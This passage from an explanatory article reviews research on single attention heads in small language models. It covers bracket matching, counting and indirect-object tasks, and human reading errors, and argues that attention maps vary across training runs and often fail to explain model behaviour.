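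The construction uses a six-layer feed-forward network, much deeper than usual, to turn the head's output into a prediction. But uniform attention also works in practice. When Wen and colleagues trained models with attention fixed to be uniform, accuracy exceeded 99%.

They then trained ordinary two-layer, one-head models on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of four. All the models reached at least 97% accuracy at predicting a closing bracket. They compared the second-layer attention maps from 40 random starts by adding up the squared differences between the attention weights on one 16-bracket text.

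| Maps compared | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Trained models with position information | 2.20 |
| Trained models without position information | 2.27 |
| Random maps | 2.85 |
| Trained models with a constrained first layer | 0.24 |

The trained maps differed from one another almost as much as random maps did, but maps can differ by much more than 2.85. Random rows tend to spread attention over many positions, which limits how much they can differ. Two rows that each put all their weight on a different position would differ by 2, so two sharply focused maps could differ by about 30 over the whole text.

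In the constrained models, the first layer supplied only bracket type and depth. This made the second-layer maps much more alike across copies, so part of the variation in ordinary models probably comes from different first layers. The maps were no easier to interpret, though, because most still didn't point to the last open bracket, and they changed with the learning rate and the way the first layer represented type and depth.

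Models that did equally well on short texts also differed in accuracy on texts of 400 to 500 brackets. Those that came closer to satisfying the balance condition tended to do better, and training models to satisfy it improved their accuracy. The condition was therefore a better sign than the heatmap of whether a model had found a general solution.

Wen and colleagues claim only that interpretable attention patterns may be infrequent, not that they can't emerge. They note that researchers often find interpretable heads in larger models trained on ordinary language. They also say that their results don't rule out understanding the circuits of a particular trained model. Their theorem shows that a model's whole method can't be inferred from one attention map.

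### Choosing a head to model human reading

Differences between copies matter even more when researchers use a head to explain something outside the model, such as how people read. In "The key to the cabinets are on the table", the verb should be "is", but readers often miss the error because "cabinets" is plural. According to one theory, a reader who reaches the verb searches memory for a noun with the right features and sometimes retrieves the wrong one.

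Ryu and Lewis (2021) pointed out that attention works similarly, comparing a query against many keys. They found a few heads in GPT-2 small whose attention tracked grammatical relations, and showed that the attention pattern in a specialised head fit this account of reading errors. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026) adapts their entropy measure to BERT-style models, using attention from the verb to the correct noun and to the misleading one.

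Timkey and Linzen (2023), in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, objected to having to find specialised heads first. GPT-2 small's 144 heads would mean 144 memory searches per word, but the theory allows only one or two. It is also unclear how to combine several heads into one measure of difficulty. Two heads might both attend from verbs to subjects, one by matching grammatical number and the other by picking a noun that makes sense as the subject. Each head would predict only one kind of error, but people make both.

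Timkey and Linzen therefore trained a model with a single attention head. The model is a recurrent network, not a transformer, and retrieves information from earlier words once per word. They trained 15 copies, five only to predict the next word and ten to predict grammatical tags as well, with two different weightings. On about 17,000 subject–verb pairs, the head gave the subject the largest weight far more often than chance. Its attention also reproduced the effects that misleading grammar and misleading meaning have on human readers.

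Training a model with only one attention head removes the need to search 144 heads for one that behaves like a human reader. But the rest of the network can still handle some of the grammar. When Timkey and Linzen trained copies with attention disabled, next-word prediction got significantly worse, but grammatical tagging did not. The head's attention map therefore can't be the whole explanation of how the network handles grammar.

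### Training a transformer with one head

One head can be enough for a simple task, but training may not find the one-head solution. In *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?*, Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues (2025) studied small transformers that judge whether a string of 0s, 1s and 2s has more 1s than 0s. They built a one-layer, one-head solution by hand, with each token represented by a single number, then tried to train models of the same design from random starts.

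The next table shows how often the trained head's output contained the answer. The researchers tested this by fitting a new linear rule to the output, so the percentages don't measure the accuracy of the model's own answers.

| Numbers per token | Single-head runs | At least 98% correct | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 100 | 74% | 17% |
| 8 | 100 | 48% | 9% |
| 2 | 300 | 9.7% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 650 | 0.6% | 0% |

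Even with 32 numbers per token, about a quarter of the runs did not reach 98%. There is only one head to show in each run, but it may count well in one copy and badly in another.

Training with 16 heads was more reliable, but it brought back the problem of choosing one. In four copies trained from different seeds, around half the heads contained the answer. But in the copy that Zsámboki and colleagues describe in most detail, when the model had to answer using a single head, it did no better than guessing with all but one of them. It needed all 16 heads for perfect accuracy, so its output layer relied on their combination even though the heads were individually informative.

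The heads that counted well gave 0s and 1s similar amounts of attention and mostly ignored 2s. When the researchers adjusted the attention by hand, heads that ignored the 2s still performed nearly perfectly with up to ten times as much attention on one of the other digits as on the other. As with brackets, very different attention maps could produce the same answer.

Other tasks may need more than one head. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models on a simplified version of the task with Mary and John. Given "John Mary Mary", for example, a model had to answer "John", the name that occurs once. A model with one layer and one head gave each name a probability of about 50%. A one-layer model with two heads was always right.

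The head in this one-head model raised the logit of whichever name it attended to. The first name must have a larger effect than the second for the model to answer "John" after "John Mary Mary", but a smaller effect for it to answer "Mary" after "John Mary John". The model failed because its head scores these two names the same way in both texts and so can't meet both requirements.

In the two-head model, one head mainly raised both names, and the other mainly raised the correct name relative to the wrong one. An explanation that showed only the second head would omit what put these two names ahead of the other four in the vocabulary.

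Adhikari also trained a two-layer model with one head per layer, which did about as well. Its second head relied on information from the first. Removing the first layer's output from the second head's queries cut accuracy by about 100%, and removing it from the values cut accuracy by about 93%. Explaining the answer therefore required both heads, even though each layer had only one. Adhikari didn't compare seeds, so we don't know whether a retrained copy would divide the work the same way.

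Having one head per layer also doesn't guarantee that attention produces the answer. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to output its input unchanged, and its attention map seemed to pick out closing brackets. That pattern is unrelated to copying the current token, which the model can do through the direct path that bypasses attention.

A model with one head per layer leaves no choice among heads in a layer, but that head's attention can still vary between training runs. The bracket models had only one second-layer head, and its attention map changed from one random start to the next.
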